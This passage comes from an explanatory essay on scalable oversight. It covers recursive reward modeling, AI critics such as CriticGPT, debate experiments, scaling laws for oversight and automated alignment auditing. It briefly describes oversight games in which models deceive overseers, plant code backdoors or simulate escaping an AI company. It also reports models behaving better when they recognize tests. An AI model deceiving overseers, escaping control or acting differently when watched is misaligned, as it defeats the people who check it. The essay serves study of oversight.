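That is about fifty times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any single paper. This is more likely when AIs do the research, because copies of a model have the same training and tend to share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose a bad assumption, as they did with the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Leike was counting on this sort of iteration too. But if a model is dangerous, developers might not discover the error until they have released the model.

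Bowkis and colleagues say that recursive reward modeling doesn't solve either part of this. Someone still has to judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about that no matter how finely they divide the question. The method also lacks a good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on each other. In the program example, the reviewer simply weighed the assistants' reports and chose a version. That may be good enough for a list of bugs the reviewer can check one by one, but it is a poor way to combine ten papers that share an assumption.

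The paper makes its argument without experiments, and it allows that Leike's method could help. Dividing up an evaluation is still useful if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. They propose testing it on tasks that only experts can judge unaided. Non-experts would evaluate the work with AI assistance, and comparing their judgments with the experts' would show whether the assistance had helped.

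## What experiments show about AI-assisted evaluation

Researchers call the kind of test that Bowkis and colleagues propose "sandwiching". It works only while there are experts whose answers researchers can trust, and in his February 2023 talk Leike wanted something more general. He said a good test task should come from real use, be too hard for people to judge alone, and have a right answer that researchers know. Few tasks meet all three conditions, since the right answer usually comes from somebody's judgment.

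Leike's workaround, which he credited to his colleague William Saunders, is to have a person or another model add a subtle flaw to a model's response to a real request. Researchers don't need to know how good the original response was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. Each evaluator then sees one of the two versions, with or without an AI assistant, and looks for the flaw. If evaluators with an assistant find more of the planted flaws, the assistant helps, at least with flaws of that kind.

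That last condition matters because planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. If the same model plants the flaws and assists the evaluators, it may spot them because they are the sort it would plant. Leike agreed that such giveaways could be hard to remove and left open how much they would matter in practice.

### Critics for summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), which Leike co-authored, reported a test of this kind three months after his post. Labelers read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

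Labelers who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They found 45% of the deliberately hidden flaws, compared with 27% without assistance. The assisted labelers could have been accepting bad criticisms, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries checked what each group had reported. They judged similar shares valid, 71% with assistance and 73% without.

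Still, most of the extra flaws were minor, and labelers with help missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most. These results are good evidence that AI can help people evaluate, but weak evidence that the help is enough on work people can't judge alone.

An assistant also has to report the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues measured the discriminator-critique gap (DC gap), the difference between the flaws a model can detect in an output and those it points out when asked. They had a model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. The first method kept the answer the model rated less likely to be flawed. The second had the model criticize both answers and kept the one whose criticism people found less serious. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting flaws that its criticisms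 leave out.

On summaries, the ratings picked better answers than the criticisms did. The gap was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that larger models alone would close it. Among the artificial tasks, the ratings did better on logic puzzles, but the criticisms did better on addition and reading comprehension. A gap doesn't prove that a model has detected a specific flaw and left it out of its criticism. As Saunders and colleagues point out, the model might rate a summary as bad because its style resembles a careless labeler's.

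Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI criticism on a harder task, finding bugs in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated criticisms of the code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT, by RLHF. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. This test favored CriticGPT because its training bugs had been planted in the same way. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors still preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

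CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its criticisms wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and included fewer nonexistent bugs. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering out mistakes.

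Reviewers who find more bugs may not judge programs more accurately, because an invented bug can lead them to reject a correct program. In July 2024 Leike described a more direct test. People judged whether a program was correct without running it, and the researchers knew the answer from test cases. People who used the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger model would give a clearer one.

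He reported more success with training a model to write solutions that are easier to check. The researchers trained one model to write correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that would convince a small verifier, and another to write wrong solutions that would convince it. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell, which is a small example of the trouble Leike expected, on a task with known answers. However, the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than it could have.

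### What the assistant should show

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% to 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

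Jain and colleagues then tried nine forms of assistance on the sentences that the AI found hard. Only one improved accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. With this form, raters saw search results and quotations from web pages but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

When raters saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, with 86% accuracy, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Raters who saw two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, were not misled but gained nothing when the AI was right.

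Giving raters this evidence-only help on the hard sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many raters had done the task before. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practiced raters who had no help. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

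This matters for building a critic because a criticism usually comes with a verdict. In the program example, the bug finder's reports are more like quotations from a web page than opinions, because the reviewer can trace each bug by hand. Reviewers can check less of a research proposal this way, so they may be more likely to adopt the assistant's opinion.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an assistant that supplied citations raised people's accuracy in reviewing debt cases by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per check by over 25%. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had people look for errors in the work of AI agents. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, but it also made them more confident without meaningfully changing their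 accuracy, which is a drawback if they are there to catch mistakes.

Debate did better with human judges in an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one.

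Weaker AI judges didn't benefit reliably. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be noise. So a method that helps people may not work when a model takes their place.

### When the model outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fails as the overseen model grows more capable than its overseer. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping. They measured general ability with Elo, a rating system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11.

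With the overseen model 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated success rates for oversight were:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less reassuring than it looks, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

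These estimates already allow for chaining, in which each overseer checks a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next overseer. The Elo formula shows when that helps. If the overseen model's score in the game is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Suppose models of equal general ability are evenly matched in the game, and each extra point of general ability adds a point in the game for either side. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, but both have to succeed, so the chain works only about 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point head start in the game over a model of equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together.

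Chaining therefore helps when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, and hurts otherwise. This condition is close to Leike's third premise, that evaluating work with help stays easier than producing it. If the premise fails, adding more levels won't make the method work.

The percentages are a poor guide to how well real oversight would work. The overseers were models working alone, not people with assistants, and the researchers had told the other models to deceive them. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but real assistants may pass their blind spots from one step to the next.

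In some fields, models can already correct the people who write the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts again and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

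This supports Leike's premise in one way, because the experts could recognize the right answer once they had a reason to look again. But it makes assistance harder to measure, because a sandwiching test built on the original solutions would have marked some correct judgments as wrong. Disagreement between the model and the expert reveals only errors they don't share. Here, it was possible to settle who was right because the problems had definite numerical answers.

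*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge research plans, using 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. One proposal in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a planted flaw, such as an unfair comparison. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Each model had to choose the sounder proposal twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times on 77.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

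Leike expected planted flaws to be quite easy to find when the evaluator can compare both versions. The score probably understates what the models can do, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for some models, and they estimate that 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid. The models favored flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. This is more worrying than the number of mistakes, because a human reviewer may well find the same designs persuasive.

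### From helping the judge to replacing the judge

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike called automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment available, though "very imperfect". Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a third model, rather than a human, judges the conversation.

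Leike used these audits as evidence of rapid progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, behaved much better than Anthropic's models from that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, behaved better still. A model can also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognize tests. After Anthropic removed it, the model recognized tests less and behaved better. Leike's best guess was that recognizing tests explained only a small part of the progress.

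He was much less positive about the kind of task that the 2022 post was meant to address. His team had focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and had made little progress. Leike said they didn't really know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning couldn't improve performance on them. If so, the failure may be due more to the available test tasks than to the methods. This is also the problem from his 2023 talk, since a fuzzy task with trustworthy labels is probably one that people can already judge.

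Automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but Leike argued that it may not have to wait until researchers solve the problem of such tasks. Researchers can turn much of it into tasks that can be scored. For example, automated audits score the alignment of released models, and automated attacks score the safeguards around them. For scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, researchers use performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap between weak supervision and ground-truth supervision that a method closes. If weak labels give 60% accuracy, true labels give 80% and a new method gives 75%, the method closes 15 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 75%.

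When nobody can define a score, AI researchers could try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and repeat them several times. Leike added that decisions based on research taste take up only a small part of his team's time. He also said that people will still be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does.

This is a reasonable plan for getting useful work out of AI, but it mostly avoids the hard problem. Calculating PGR requires true labels, so a high score on tasks that have them may not carry over to tasks that don't. The time spent on a decision also doesn't show how much depends on it. A commenter on the post objected that all research involves fuzzy judgments, including what to plot and which patterns to report, so people can't separate them out and check them.

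Peer review is one of Leike's main examples of efficient evaluation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added an AI-written review to the human reviews for all 22,977 papers under full review. Generating the AI reviews took less than a day. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred them to the human reviews on technical accuracy, although this doesn't show that the AI reviews were more accurate.

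Automated auditing gives AI a larger role than recursive reward modeling, which keeps a person as the judge. In an audit, AI runs the test and gives the verdict, while people choose the scenarios and decide what to do about the scores. Leike also reported that Claude was doing most of his team's transcript reading. His earlier safeguard, having people directly check a sample of each assistant's work, becomes more important here because a mistake shared by the auditor and the judge could otherwise make bad behavior look good.
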